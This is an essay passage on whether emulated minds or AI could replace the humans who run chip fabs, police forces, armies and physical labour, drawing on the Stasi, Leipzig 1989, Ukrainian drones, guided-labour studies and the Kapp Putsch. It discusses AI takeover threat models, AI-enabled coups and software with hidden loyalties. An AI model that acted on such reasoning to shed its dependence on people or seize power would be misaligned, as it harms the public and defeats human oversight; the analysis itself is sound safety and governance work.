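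Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a problem. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge because there is money in it. She also expects AI systems to become good at learning unfamiliar work from textbooks and experiments, doing it badly at first and then improving.

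An emulated fab engineer would keep her unwritten knowledge, but only of the machines she had worked on, as they were before she died, since mapping a brain destroys it. A group could make ten thousand copies of her and still lack knowledge of the machines she had never used. Suppose a factory depends on 1,000 such pieces of knowledge and each expert has a random ten of them. A hundred emulated experts would cover about 63 percent, and three hundred would cover about 95 percent. Choosing experts carefully would cover more, but the group would have to find people in the right jobs who were near the end of their lives and willing to take part.

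Copies could work out the rest by trial and error. They could study a failed wafer at a thousand times human speed and run as many experiments in parallel as their machines allowed, but a test that needs a complete production run would still take about three months. The departed staff also knew about some faults that appear only after years of use, and copies could not learn about those any faster by thinking harder.

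### Whether losing human suppliers is self-defeating

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself. It was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario of a conflict with a powerful AI, in which everyone on Earth might suddenly fall over dead. People run the power plants, make the spare parts and manufacture the GPUs, which AI Impacts says last about five to seven years. Their knowledge is spread across companies and countries, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy. An AI with long-term goals would therefore take an enormous risk by killing everyone before it could replace them.

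AI Impacts argues that even a very clever AI couldn't be confident of doing everything itself without practice, and that people would notice it practising. It is much easier to see that an AI is manufacturing chips or maintaining its own grid than to detect deception in its answers. The AI could instead persuade or force the necessary workers to help, but there are a great many of them in many countries. AI Impacts admits that its argument doesn't cover an AI that doesn't care about surviving.

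A small group with emulations is unlikely to want everybody dead, because its human members need food and doctors. The argument still applies to it, because it might lose its suppliers through war, sanctions or mass refusal to work for it, and its computers would then stop for the same reasons. But the point about detection is weaker. A company that automates its own chip factory looks like any other company trying to save money, so the group could practise openly for years. Practising every job at its suppliers, and at their suppliers, would be harder without owning them.

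One commenter on the AI Impacts post objects that it gives too little weight to what an AI could do to reduce these problems. Stockpiles would cover the first years, solar panels would replace the grid, and robots could scavenge chips and panels from homes and abandoned data centres. In an extreme version of this reply, a single skilled mind starts with one chip, a solar panel and two teleoperated robots. Each salvaged chip adds another mind, and the robots build more robots from scrap. The minds would not need to make chips for a long time, because people would have left so many behind.

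This is a good answer to the claim that everything would stop within weeks. It works less well for a large workforce, which needs a campus like Abilene rather than a few rooftop solar panels. It also assumes robots that can already repair each other with scavenged materials. Cotra similarly argues that an AI system might be capable of maintaining a power grid and still struggle if all the people died suddenly, because nobody had yet put the robots in place.

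Whether the group survives then depends on how long it takes to learn to make chips. Suppose it has no spares and 5 percent of its machines fail each year. If learning takes five years, it will still have 77 percent of its computing power when the first new chips arrive. If learning takes twenty years, which would fit Lee's guess of decades, it will have 36 percent. At the worst of the IBM rates, with no spares or repairs, it would have less than 5 percent after five years and almost nothing after twenty. A 5 percent failure rate leaves plenty of time for trial and error, so the failure rate of unattended hardware matters at least as much as Cotra and Lee's dispute over know-how.

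The group could shorten the wait by making cruder chips. Today's fabs use extremely complicated machines because they have to produce huge numbers of chips cheaply. Electron beams can draw fine patterns directly on a wafer with much simpler equipment, but so slowly that no ordinary company would use them for mass production. A group that cared more about independence than cost might fill warehouses with electron-beam machines. The robots already looking after its computers would then also have to build the warehouses, power the machines and keep everything in repair.

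## Police and soldiers

Shulman suggested that a ruler could staff an army and a police force with copies of one loyal person. The Stasi, communist East Germany's secret police, is a good test of the idea because many of its files survived and historians know roughly what its departments did. Münkel (2015), in *Staatssicherheit*, counts about 91,000 full-time staff in October 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants. The Soviet KGB had about one for every 600.

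### What the Stasi's staff did

Much of the Stasi's work was reading and listening. Its staff steamed letters open in closed rooms at post offices, read them, glued them shut and tried to return them within twelve hours. Others tapped telephones, and by the late 1980s their equipment could pick up as many as 4,000 domestic calls at once. Listening to 4,000 lines day and night would have taken 16,800 people working forty-hour weeks, but the department responsible had about 1,000. A copied workforce could supply the missing listeners in an afternoon, although transcription software can now do much of this work instead.

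The table gives the approximate number of staff in seven departments in 1988 or 1989. Most of the numbers come from Münkel and the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents.

| Department | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and parcels | 2,000 | Opening and reading post |
| Domestic telephones | 1,000 | Tapping lines, planting microphones, listening |
| Foreign telephones and radio | 2,900 | Interception |
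| Churches, culture and opposition | 1,500 | Running informers, keeping files |
| Criminal investigation | 1,200 | Interrogation, preparing cases |
| Observation, searches and arrests | 4,500 | Following, searching and arresting people |
| Guard regiment | 11,000 | Guarding buildings, military duties |

These departments employed about a quarter of the Stasi's staff. Nearly two-thirds of that quarter worked in the last two departments, where most jobs required a physical body. Copies could not have replaced all of the other three-quarters either, since they included passport officers at the border and the shop assistants on the Politburo's housing estate.

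Interrogation falls in between. Stasi investigators worked closely with separate departments that made the arrests and ran the prisons, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. An emulated interrogator could question a prisoner over a screen, but somebody else would have to fetch him from his cell, feed him and stop him from hurting himself.

The Stasi also had informers, about 189,000 of them in 1989 according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). Münkel explains that people hid their opinions because they could be punished for them, so the Stasi needed someone listening in pubs and at family parties. About 30,000 informers helped only by lending flats, telephones or letterboxes for secret contacts. Fewer than 4,000 worked their way into groups that the Stasi considered hostile. An emulation could read every message in a country, but it could not meet people in a pub and get them to confide in it. Microphones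 in phones might replace some informers today, but they could not do the informers' other job of befriending members of an opposition group and starting arguments until the group fell apart.

The Stasi-Mediathek reports that more than 200 of the 461 staff at the Berlin headquarters of the Stasi's department for churches, culture and opposition ran informers. They usually met their informers in secret flats and used the meetings to overcome any scruples the informers had. Copies could hold such conversations by telephone, though perhaps less persuasively.

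Ordinary police officers spend more of their time outdoors, but British officers who kept diaries for a consultants' report published in 2001 still spent 43 percent of their time in the police station, largely on paperwork and processing prisoners. If copies took over all of that work, 57 officers could spend as many hours outside as 100 did before. The real saving would be smaller, because some of the work, such as searching prisoners, is physical.

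Shulman may have had the policing of emulations in mind. He describes teams of copies, protected inside a shared program, that would observe and test every citizen for breaches of a treaty. If most citizens are emulations too, the police can inspect a suspect's software and arrest her by pausing it, which is easier than catching a human who can run away.

### How many people it takes to hold a town

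In 1995 James Quinlivan, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, compared the size of forces that had kept or restored order in different places. Ordinary policing in the United States took two to three officers per 1,000 inhabitants. The hardest cases, such as Northern Ireland and colonial Malaya, took about 20. East Germany in 1989 had five to six Stasi staff per 1,000 inhabitants and about 80,000 ordinary police, or roughly another five per 1,000. It also had its own army and about 340,000 Soviet soldiers stationed there.

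Holding a hostile country of East Germany's size would take about 328,000 people, at 20 per 1,000 residents. Fewer robots could do it, because each can work more hours. Keeping one post occupied all week takes 4.2 people on forty-hour weeks, or 1.2 robots that each work twenty hours a day. If robots were as good as people at every part of the job, about 94,000 would be enough. That is more than nine years of world humanoid production at Cotra's figure of roughly 10,000 a year, although production is rising.

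A robot's slowness matters less in police and military work than in a factory. A robot can guard a gate as well as a person if it can recognise visitors and stop them. But a robot that takes six times as long as a person is nearly useless in a chase or a fight.

Copies could further reduce the number of officers needed by predicting where crowds will gather, so that a force can keep most of its people there and leave other streets unguarded. But in Leipzig in 1989 the authorities knew the place, the day and roughly the hour of the protests and still failed to stop them.

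### Leipzig on 9 October 1989

People in Leipzig had been marching on Mondays after prayers at the Nikolaikirche, a church in the city centre. On 2 October the police used truncheons against them. On 7 October, the state's fortieth anniversary, police beat demonstrators in several cities. The next Leipzig march was due two days later. The party leader, Erich Honecker, had told local officials to prevent further disturbances, and a militia commander had written in the local newspaper that his men would defend socialism, with weapons if necessary. Hospitals were preparing for casualties.

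The authorities had about 8,000 police, soldiers, militia members and Stasi staff in the city. About 70,000 people came to march, far more than officials had expected. Some militia members had stayed at home or said they would not act against fellow citizens. The conductor Kurt Masur, two other well-known residents and three local party secretaries appealed for calm over the city's loudspeakers.

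Helmut Hackenberg, who was running the local party while its leader was ill, telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, and could not get an immediate decision. As the crowd approached the main station, Hackenberg and the police chief told their forces to hold back and act only in self-defence. By the time Krenz rang back to agree, the marchers had gone most of the way around the ring road. Nobody fired a shot. Honecker lost power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened a month after the march.

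Refusal in the ranks was only part of the reason the police did not attack the protesters in Leipzig. If every policeman there had been a machine, the missing militia members would not have mattered, but Hackenberg would still have had to order an attack on 70,000 people without clear backing from Berlin or any sign that Soviet troops would help. The Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit* attributes the lack of a violent solution to changes abroad, in society and within the state apparatus. That autumn, even Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, argued for options he had condemned as capitulation eight years earlier, when Poland's communists faced a similar crisis.

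The Stasi chose its staff for loyalty about as carefully as any employer could. The same political standards applied in principle to everyone from kitchen helpers to the minister, according to the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv, and recruits swore to fight the enemies of socialism at the risk of their lives. Münkel describes how this loyalty wore away during the 1980s. Staff saw West Germany buy the freedom of political prisoners they had helped to convict, and saw more and more people apply to emigrate. Meanwhile, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was announcing reforms that their own party rejected. When citizens occupied local Stasi offices on 4 and 5 December 1989, the heavily armed staff did not resist by force, the Stasi-Mediathek reports.

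Copies made each morning from a file saved in 1975 would have avoided this disillusionment, but they would also have understood the country less well every year. The human Stasi already understood it poorly. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) argues that its officers shared the party's narrow ideological view and gave the leadership a distorted picture of society, which encouraged it to resist reform. It adds that even during the revolution, the officers thought that presenting party policy vigorously could cure the discontent. A million analysts copied from one loyal officer would read far more letters, but they could all misread them in the same way.

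### When security forces refuse

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Peaceful campaigns with many participants were more likely to win over soldiers and police, and campaigns that won them over were much more likely to succeed. The causation probably runs partly the other way, because soldiers also desert rulers who seem about to lose. Naunihal Singh found that officers during military coups mostly try to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Their choice of side can therefore depend more on what they expect their colleagues to do than on which side they prefer.

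Recruitment also affects loyalty. Eva Bellin, who studies Arab armies, argues that officers promoted on merit can expect to keep their careers after a ruler falls, while those who owe their jobs to family or sectarian ties have more reason to fight for him. In 2011 the Egyptian and Tunisian armies declined to save their presidents. Bahrain's security forces, recruited mostly from the Sunni minority and from abroad, stayed loyal when largely Shia crowds protested.

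A ruler could take this kind of recruitment to its extreme by copying one person who has no friends in the crowd and no prospects under another government. Copying also changes the chance that anyone refuses an order. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has a 5 percent chance of refusing an order to fire. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 99.4 percent, and the others may follow him. If they are copies of one mind in the same state and situation, they will probably all refuse or all obey, so the chance that nobody refuses is 95 percent.

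The average number of refusals is five in both cases. A ruler with ordinary soldiers almost always faces some disobedience and can often contain it. A ruler with copies would usually face none, but would occasionally lose the whole force at once. Shulman proposes testing the copies in staged situations, which might reduce the 5 percent chance that they refuse. But the crucial order may be unlike anything in the tests, and the copies would soon diverge because each would be facing a different person.

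### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's factories made more than two million drones in 2024, most of them small and cheap. Early in 2025, researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that such drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, even though most attack drones never reached their targets.

Even with its drones, Ukraine had 880,000 people under arms in January 2025, according to President Zelensky. A small attack drone usually has a crew of two to four, including a pilot and someone who prepares the aircraft. Copies could replace the pilot, but somebody would still have to fit the battery, repair the aerial and drive the next load to the front. Most of the drones' motors, magnets and batteries came from China or contained Chinese parts.

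Large military drones have needed even more people. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. Many were pilots, or analysts who watched its video, so copies could do much of the work, but not the ground crew's.

Ukraine planned to supply 15,000 ground robots to its forces in 2025, mainly to carry supplies and evacuate wounded soldiers. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots in an attack without infantry. The drones then led the prisoners to Ukrainian lines, where people took custody of them. Another Ukrainian unit said one armed robot had held a position for 45 days, with servicing and fresh ammunition about every two days.

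Holding a trench for six weeks is impressive for a machine, but policing a town is harder. Most people who approach a trench at the front are enemies, while nearly everyone in a town is a resident with a reason to be there. A police robot has to work every day, climb stairs, look inside bags and let almost everybody pass unharmed, whereas an attack drone has to work for perhaps half an hour and doesn't need to come back. Mechanising destruction would therefore give a ruler much less control over a population than one might expect from the number of drones.

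### Police drones and patrol robots

Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018, often ahead of a patrol car. After roughly 20,000 flights, the department reported that the footage had avoided the need to send an officer in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. Emulated pilots could extend drone coverage to every call in the city. In the other cases, someone still had to go to the scene to separate people fighting, take a statement or give first aid.

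Ground robots have done less. In September 2023, New York's police began testing a wheeled robot weighing about 400 pounds in the Times Square subway station. It cost about $9 an hour to lease, could not climb stairs and was escorted by police officers. The trial ended after a few months. An emulated officer controlling the robot could have given tourists better directions, but the robot still could not have climbed stairs.

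Legged robots can climb stairs, and dozens of North American bomb squads and tactical teams use Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In March 2024, Massachusetts police sent one into a house where an armed man had barricaded himself. The robot found the man, who knocked it over and then shot it. Police used tear gas and eventually arrested him. The robot was exposed to danger that an officer or a dog would otherwise have faced, but it could not make the arrest.

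### Automated forces as the loss of a check on rulers

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove one of the main obstacles to seizing power. Leaders who wanted to rule illegally have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some have failed because they refused. AI systems that replaced them might obey one leader, openly or through a loyalty hidden in the software. Davidson and his colleagues also worry that a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems.

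The argument also applies to emulations, except that a ruler would choose a loyal person to emulate instead of training a loyal system. But until robots can make arrests, human police officers can refuse to make them.

Binder argues more broadly that governments became accountable partly because they needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation could make every state resemble one that lives on oil. The comparison is imperfect because rulers of oil states, though freed from dependence on taxpayers, still employ large numbers of soldiers and police who might turn on them. Automated forces would remove that constraint too.

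Human soldiers have often obeyed, which is one reason to doubt that so much would be lost. In Beijing, four months before the Leipzig march, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the army cleared the square, killing hundreds of people or more. But rulers can seldom be sure which officers will refuse, so the risk of refusal may restrain them even when nobody disobeys.

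A second doubt concerns the people who repair the robots and make their parts. If the 94,000 police robots each broke down once every 1,000 hours and each repair took a mechanic ten hours, about 3,300 mechanics working forty-hour weeks could keep up. With a breakdown every 100 hours, the number would rise to 33,000. These figures exclude the people who make the parts, but in either case the ruler would depend directly on far fewer people than the 328,000 police and soldiers the robots replaced. The mechanics could still refuse to work. It would be easier to select and pay 3,300 people carefully than 328,000, although each would be harder to replace.

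Anyone who replaces human soldiers has to trust the replacements. If AI systems run the army and turn out to have aims of their own, no human army is left to stop them. Emulations would bring back the older problem of military coups. A ruler who fills the ranks with copies of one officer gives that officer an army, and she may come to think that she should be in charge. People, or copies of somebody else, would have to check the copies for signs of this.

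Davidson and his colleagues propose that AI systems in the armed forces should obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, that independent experts should check them for hidden loyalties, and that no single person should control them all. If this worked, such systems might refuse an illegal order more reliably than frightened conscripts do. A government could try the same with emulations by copying several people known for their integrity, so that one officer's change of mind could not decide what the whole force did. It would have to accept more disagreement in the ranks, which a ruler planning to stay in power illegally would want to use copies to eliminate.

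## Unskilled workers directed by expert minds

The 3,300 mechanics who might keep a ruler's police robots running would be hard to replace, because each would have spent years learning the trade. A copied workforce could include any number of expert mechanics, but they could not do the physical work themselves. Until robots are good enough to do it, a copy could direct an untrained person through a camera and earpiece. The group would still need someone at the machine, but that person would not have to understand how it works.

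Some warehouse workers already spend their shifts following directions from a computer. A voice in a headset tells them which shelf to go to and how many boxes to take, and they read out a number to confirm that they are in the right place. Fetching boxes takes little skill, so direction would matter more in jobs where it could replace years of training.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models firms in which less knowledgeable people handle routine problems and pass the exceptions to experts. Adding AI that knows as much as the experts leaves people with work that requires less knowledge. The model covers knowledge work, not repairs, but its AI is a program that imitates people, so the result should also hold for emulations.

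Directed labour could also reduce the number of people a site needs, even if nobody worked faster. Suppose a remote mine employs an electrician, a hydraulics fitter and a network technician, and each is busy a fifth of the time. One directed worker could do all three jobs and be busy three-fifths of the time.

### Experiments with remote experts

*Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks* (Kraut, Miller and Siegel, 1996) tested a setup very close to the camera and earpiece. Sixty students each wore a hard hat fitted with a camera, headphones and a tiny screen that displayed a repair manual. They had to replace a bicycle's saddle, adjust its front brakes and install a derailleur, which moves the chain between gears. Some worked alone, while others could talk to a bicycle mechanic in another room.

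Students helped by a mechanic took an average of 7.5 minutes per task, compared with 16.5 minutes for those working alone. They were also more likely to finish all three tasks (93 percent against 62 percent), and their repairs earned 79 percent of the available quality points, compared with 51 percent. A student one standard deviation above average in mechanical skill was only 2.4 minutes faster, about a quarter of the time the mechanic's help saved.

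Help from a human expert saved little labour, since two people working for 7.5 minutes use 15 minutes of labour and one student alone needed 16.5. If the expert were a copy that cost almost nothing to run, only the student's 7.5 minutes would matter. But even with help, the students missed a fifth of the quality points, and mistakes on a machine with brakes can be dangerous.

The camera made no measurable difference to how well the students did, although those whose mechanic could only hear them had to describe what they were doing more often. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (2004) reports the same result from a later bicycle experiment. Pairs were much faster when the expert stood beside the worker than when they could only talk, but a head-mounted camera gave no improvement over sound alone. An expert beside the worker can point at the right part, while one watching a blurry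 video from another room has to describe it.

Newer headsets let a remote expert point to parts of a machine. Coupry, Richard and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Extended Reality Techniques to Improve Remote Collaborative Maintenance Operations*, had an expert guide people working on a fourteen-valve heat exchanger they had never seen before. On an ordinary video call the expert described each valve, but with the headset the expert could highlight it on a virtual model that the worker saw in front of him. The 20 people with headsets took 624 seconds on average, compared with 764 for the 19 on video calls, and made fewer mistakes.

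Direction is less useful once people know the job. In *Augmenting Learning with Augmented Reality* (2023), workers assembled part of a marine engine with instructions either on paper or in a headset. The two groups took about the same time, and most headset users said they no longer needed the instructions after two or three rounds. *Evaluating Digital Work Instructions with Augmented Reality versus Paper-based Documents* (Eversberg and Lambrecht, 2023) found a moderate gain among ten experienced metalworkers, who repaired turbine blades 21 percent faster with digital instructions than with their usual paperwork.

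An expert advising remotely should therefore help most with jobs that a worker rarely does. These are the jobs that remain at highly automated mines and data centres, where a particular pump may fail once a year.

Replacing a directed worker would still make the work less efficient for a while. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (2026), pairs of people built block towers, with one giving instructions and the other following them. Over four rounds, their success rate rose from 74 to 98 percent as their instructions became shorter. Every copy of an experienced instructor would already know this shorthand, but a new worker would have to learn it.

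### Guidance from AI

AI systems have also begun to do the expert's part. In Frederiksen (2026), *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions*, an AI talked 20 people through a simple wiring repair, and 19 succeeded. The participants told the AI the colour of a sticker, connected the wires it named and checked that a lamp came on. The AI couldn't see the wires and relied on what people told it. Conversations averaged about 20 turns, when nine would have been enough.

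An AI that can see the work can warn people before they make a mistake. In *TanCRAFT*, Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) filmed 20 people from above as they arranged flat geometric pieces into animal shapes. Software predicted where each piece was going and sounded a warning if that was the wrong part of the animal. People made 0.9 mistakes per puzzle with these warnings, 1.95 when the warning came after the mistake and 4.9 with no help. With early warnings, 70 percent finished within four minutes, compared with 45 percent with no help.

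In a separate test on recordings, however, only 45 percent of the software's warnings were correct. An AI can also fail to give a warning when one is needed. *Omni-Life* (2026) describes an assistant that was supposed to correct someone assembling a toy excavator. The arm was on backwards, a mistake an emulated mechanic would probably have noticed, but the assistant said nothing during the five seconds when it should have pointed this out.

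Ultrasound is a harder test, because the operator has to tilt and slide a probe over the patient until a clear picture appears. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), eight nurses who had never used ultrasound received half a day's training and practised on up to nine patients each. Sonographers usually study for at least two years. The nurses then used AI guidance to scan the hearts of 240 patients, and cardiologists judged every scan good enough for the four main assessments. Of eight further assessments, the hardest was the size of a large vein, for which 78 percent of the nurses' scans were adequate, compared with 98 percent of the experts'. The software's maker paid for the trial, which had no comparison group of nurses scanning without guidance.

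Results outside large hospitals were worse. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026) followed ten beginners in rural Australia, including two doctors, who scanned 181 patients with AI guidance. They got usable pictures from one position on the chest in 72 percent of patients and from another in 55 percent. Scans were better after a user's first ten, but that pattern disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between users.

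In two shorter trials, AI guidance didn't help novices. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* reports that novices took a median of 85 seconds to find the correct view of the abdomen with AI and 53 seconds without it, and their images were no better with AI. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*, found that guidance improved heart images only for experienced users. But the review *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* cites randomised trials in which novices did benefit. Practice may explain part of the difference, because novices also have to learn to follow directions while holding a probe.

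The largest trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave the least encouraging result. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading chatbots. After eight weeks of practical work, 5.2 percent of the chatbot group and 6.6 percent of the internet group had completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chatbot users tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

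These people had expert knowledge available but nobody directing them. They had to work out the right question to ask, about 23 times a day, and the chatbots sometimes gave wrong technical answers. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it let them watch somebody's hands. AI models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and an emulated technician watching through a camera could speak up without being asked. Still, the trial suggests that a novice with access to an expert may not be able to do everything the expert can.

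### The tenfold estimate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how much directed labour could add to a whole economy. They call it a rough research note. It describes a stage before robots take over physical work, in which workers carry phones with cameras and microphones and AI advises each of them in real time. The AI also uses the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects.

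They expect this to make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. They also expect the number of manual workers to double as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over. Together, these changes would multiply physical output by twelve, which they round to ten. The argument applies quite well to emulations, because copies would also displace office workers and could supply an expert for every labourer.

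Part of their evidence for the first factor is pay. The best-paid American labourers earn $26 an hour, twice as much as the worst paid, who earn $13, but only a third more than those in the middle of the range. Pay also depends on local living costs, unions and how dangerous the job is, which expert guidance through an earpiece can't change.

Their better evidence comes from studies within firms, which suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. A 1990 review by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, cited in the online essay *AI's most important number has never been measured*, points to a similar gap. It puts the standard deviation of output at 19 percent of the average in simple jobs and 32 percent in moderately complex ones. If output follows a bell curve, the top 1 percent of workers produce about 50 percent more than the average in simple jobs and about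 85 percent more in moderately complex ones.

The gap is probably real, but closing it would require nearly everyone to work as well as the best workers. The bicycle mechanics more than doubled their students' speed, but those students were beginners. Davidson and Hadshar start from the average person already doing the job, who is more like the turbine repairers. If such workers took 21 percent less time on each task, they could do about a quarter more work in an hour.

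Counts of output may understate what experts could add, because they leave out the quality of the work. A pipe-fitter of average speed whose joints never leak is worth far more to a data centre than a faster one whose leaks flood a hall. An emulated expert who inspected every joint as the worker made it might prevent most leaks without making anyone faster.

The second factor comes from the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average. Much of that difference may come from equipment. A driver in a 300-tonne truck moves more than three times as much rock per trip as a driver in a 90-tonne truck, and advice won't increase the smaller truck's capacity. Top firms may also hire better workers, in which case the first two factors partly count the same advantage twice. But good organisation also matters, and copies could provide a lot of it. At Abilene, quick replanning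 by office staff avoided about four months of delay.

Doubling the number of manual workers would double output only if they also had twice as many tools, vehicles and places to work. Adding workers also does not help a small group that wants to depend on fewer people, so only the first two factors matter for that purpose.

In the cautious column below, the figure for workers is the turbine repairers' gain. The figure for organisations rests on a guess that expert direction closes a quarter of the gap between average and top firms.

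| Factor | Forethought | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.25 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.5 |
| Output per worker | 6 | 1.9 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 2 |
| Total output | 12, rounded to 10 | 3.75 |

By Davidson and Hadshar's figures, a group could replace 6,000 ordinary workers with 1,000 directed ones. By the cautious figures, it would need about 3,200 directed workers. Either would be a large reduction, but the group would still depend on a substantial workforce.

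### Strength, practice, safety and consent

An expert can stop a worker from lifting badly but can't make him strong enough to drag a heavy hose through mud. Many of the office workers who lost their jobs to copies would be too old or unfit for the heaviest work.

Spoken instructions are too slow to guide practised movements such as welding. A welder has to keep the torch at the right distance and angle while moving it steadily. If the torch moves five millimetres a second and a correction takes a second to say and act on, the worker spoils five millimetres of the joint before the correction takes effect. Running the emulated expert faster wouldn't help, because she would still have to speak slowly enough for the worker to understand. She could explain the fault afterwards and have the worker try again on scrap metal, which is how people learn to weld now.

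Expert direction could therefore shorten an electrician's apprenticeship, but more for some tasks than for others. At a site like Abilene, a newcomer could pull and label cables on his first day with an emulated electrician watching. Bending conduit neatly would take practice. Connecting high-voltage equipment would be dangerous even if he had steady hands, because the expert can see only what the camera shows and can't smell burning insulation. If the link to the expert failed mid-task, he would be left at an open panel without knowing which parts were live.

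Licensing rules exist partly because of such dangers. Texas requires 8,000 hours of supervised work, or about four years, before someone can become a journeyman electrician. A company using directed workers would have to persuade the state that an emulated supervisor was good enough. A group that governed the state could change the rule, but that wouldn't make the work safer.

People may also dislike being directed all day. Mokhtar and colleagues cite experiments in which unwanted messages made people slower, more error-prone, annoyed and anxious. In their own study, they tried a continuous tone that grew louder as a mistake became more likely. People made very few mistakes with it, but they took longer than with occasional warnings (170 seconds against 149) and found the task more demanding. A considerate expert would say less as the worker improved, but workers would know that the camera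 was still recording every pause and every trip to the toilet.

People may trust an AI's guidance less when the task is physical. In Frederiksen's earlier on-screen version of the wiring task, participants rated the AI's competence and trustworthiness at 5.74 out of 7, while those who did the physical task rated them at 4.87. Frederiksen suggests that people handling real wires may have worried more about making mistakes. A worker who doubts spoken instructions may hesitate, or ignore them at a critical moment.

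### AI agents that hire people

Finding people willing to take orders from software has been easy so far. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* counts more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

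That is about 49 registered workers for each advertisement, and registering does not guarantee work. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who tried for two days and earned nothing. The company says on its page at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that it is also testing an AI-managed laundromat, which is closer to the steady work that an emulated workforce would need. Emulations could hire people through the same site, but people who sign up for one-off tasks such as counting pigeons may not be available to repair a pump in the middle of the night.

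### A thousand people with cameras

In their debate about AI, Cotra asks Lee to imagine a population of AIs that depends on a thousand unskilled workers with head-mounted cameras and earpieces, instead of specialists who know how to run a chip factory. She wants to know whether this could happen many years before AI needs no people at all.

Lee says it definitely could. He thinks AI could make all of a society's high-level decisions and tell people exactly what to do a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably. But he doesn't accept the number and suggests tens of millions of people instead.

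Cotra then explains that millions of robots would do most of the physical work, and her thousand people would fill the gaps, as people do in factories that are almost fully automated. Lee still disagrees, because the gaps are spread over so many mines, forests and cable routes. When pressed, he is unsure whether the work would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

Expert direction answers only part of Lee's objection. It would let one person do many jobs at a site, but it wouldn't let him be at two sites at once. A thousand people working forty-hour weeks can staff about 240 posts around the clock, while the Greater Nammuldi mine alone has about 400 people on site at any time. Cotra's number therefore depends mostly on how much the robots could do.

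Lee also hopes that people wouldn't put up with such an arrangement. Whether they could refuse depends on their bargaining power, which the next section discusses. Cotra thinks the number of people needed matters because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands might get by with a few whom it had coerced and others who had willingly changed sides. A small group with emulations would have the same advantage, and could start with its own members and their friends.

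## Strikes, migrant workers and the power to withhold labour

A small group that needs a thousand electricians has to keep them at work, but it doesn't have to give them any say. It can pay them well, threaten them, or replace them with workers who ask for less. Strikes have brought down some governments, while others have outlasted very large strikes. The outcome seems to depend less on how many workers a ruler needs than on how long he can manage without them.

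### The Kapp Putsch

On the night of 12 March 1920, a brigade of five to six thousand men marched on Berlin to overthrow Germany's elected government. General Walther von Lüttwitz had ordered the march, and Wolfgang Kapp, an official from East Prussia, proclaimed himself chancellor the next morning. Almost all the senior army commanders had refused to fight the rebels, so most of the cabinet fled, leaving behind a call for a general strike that up to 12 million people joined.

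A strike against the Kapp Putsch in March 1920 left Berlin without trams, buses, underground trains, gas or electricity, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories. Price (1920), who reported from Berlin for a British newspaper, wrote in *Morgan Philips Price on Workers’ Councils and the Kapp Putsch (March-April, 1920)* that the water was off too. Kapp's regime threatened strike leaders and pickets with death, but the strike spread until hardly any trains ran. When the regime sent an emergency technical corps to restore water and electricity, crowds fought it in the streets. Kapp resigned on 17 March, less than five days after taking power.

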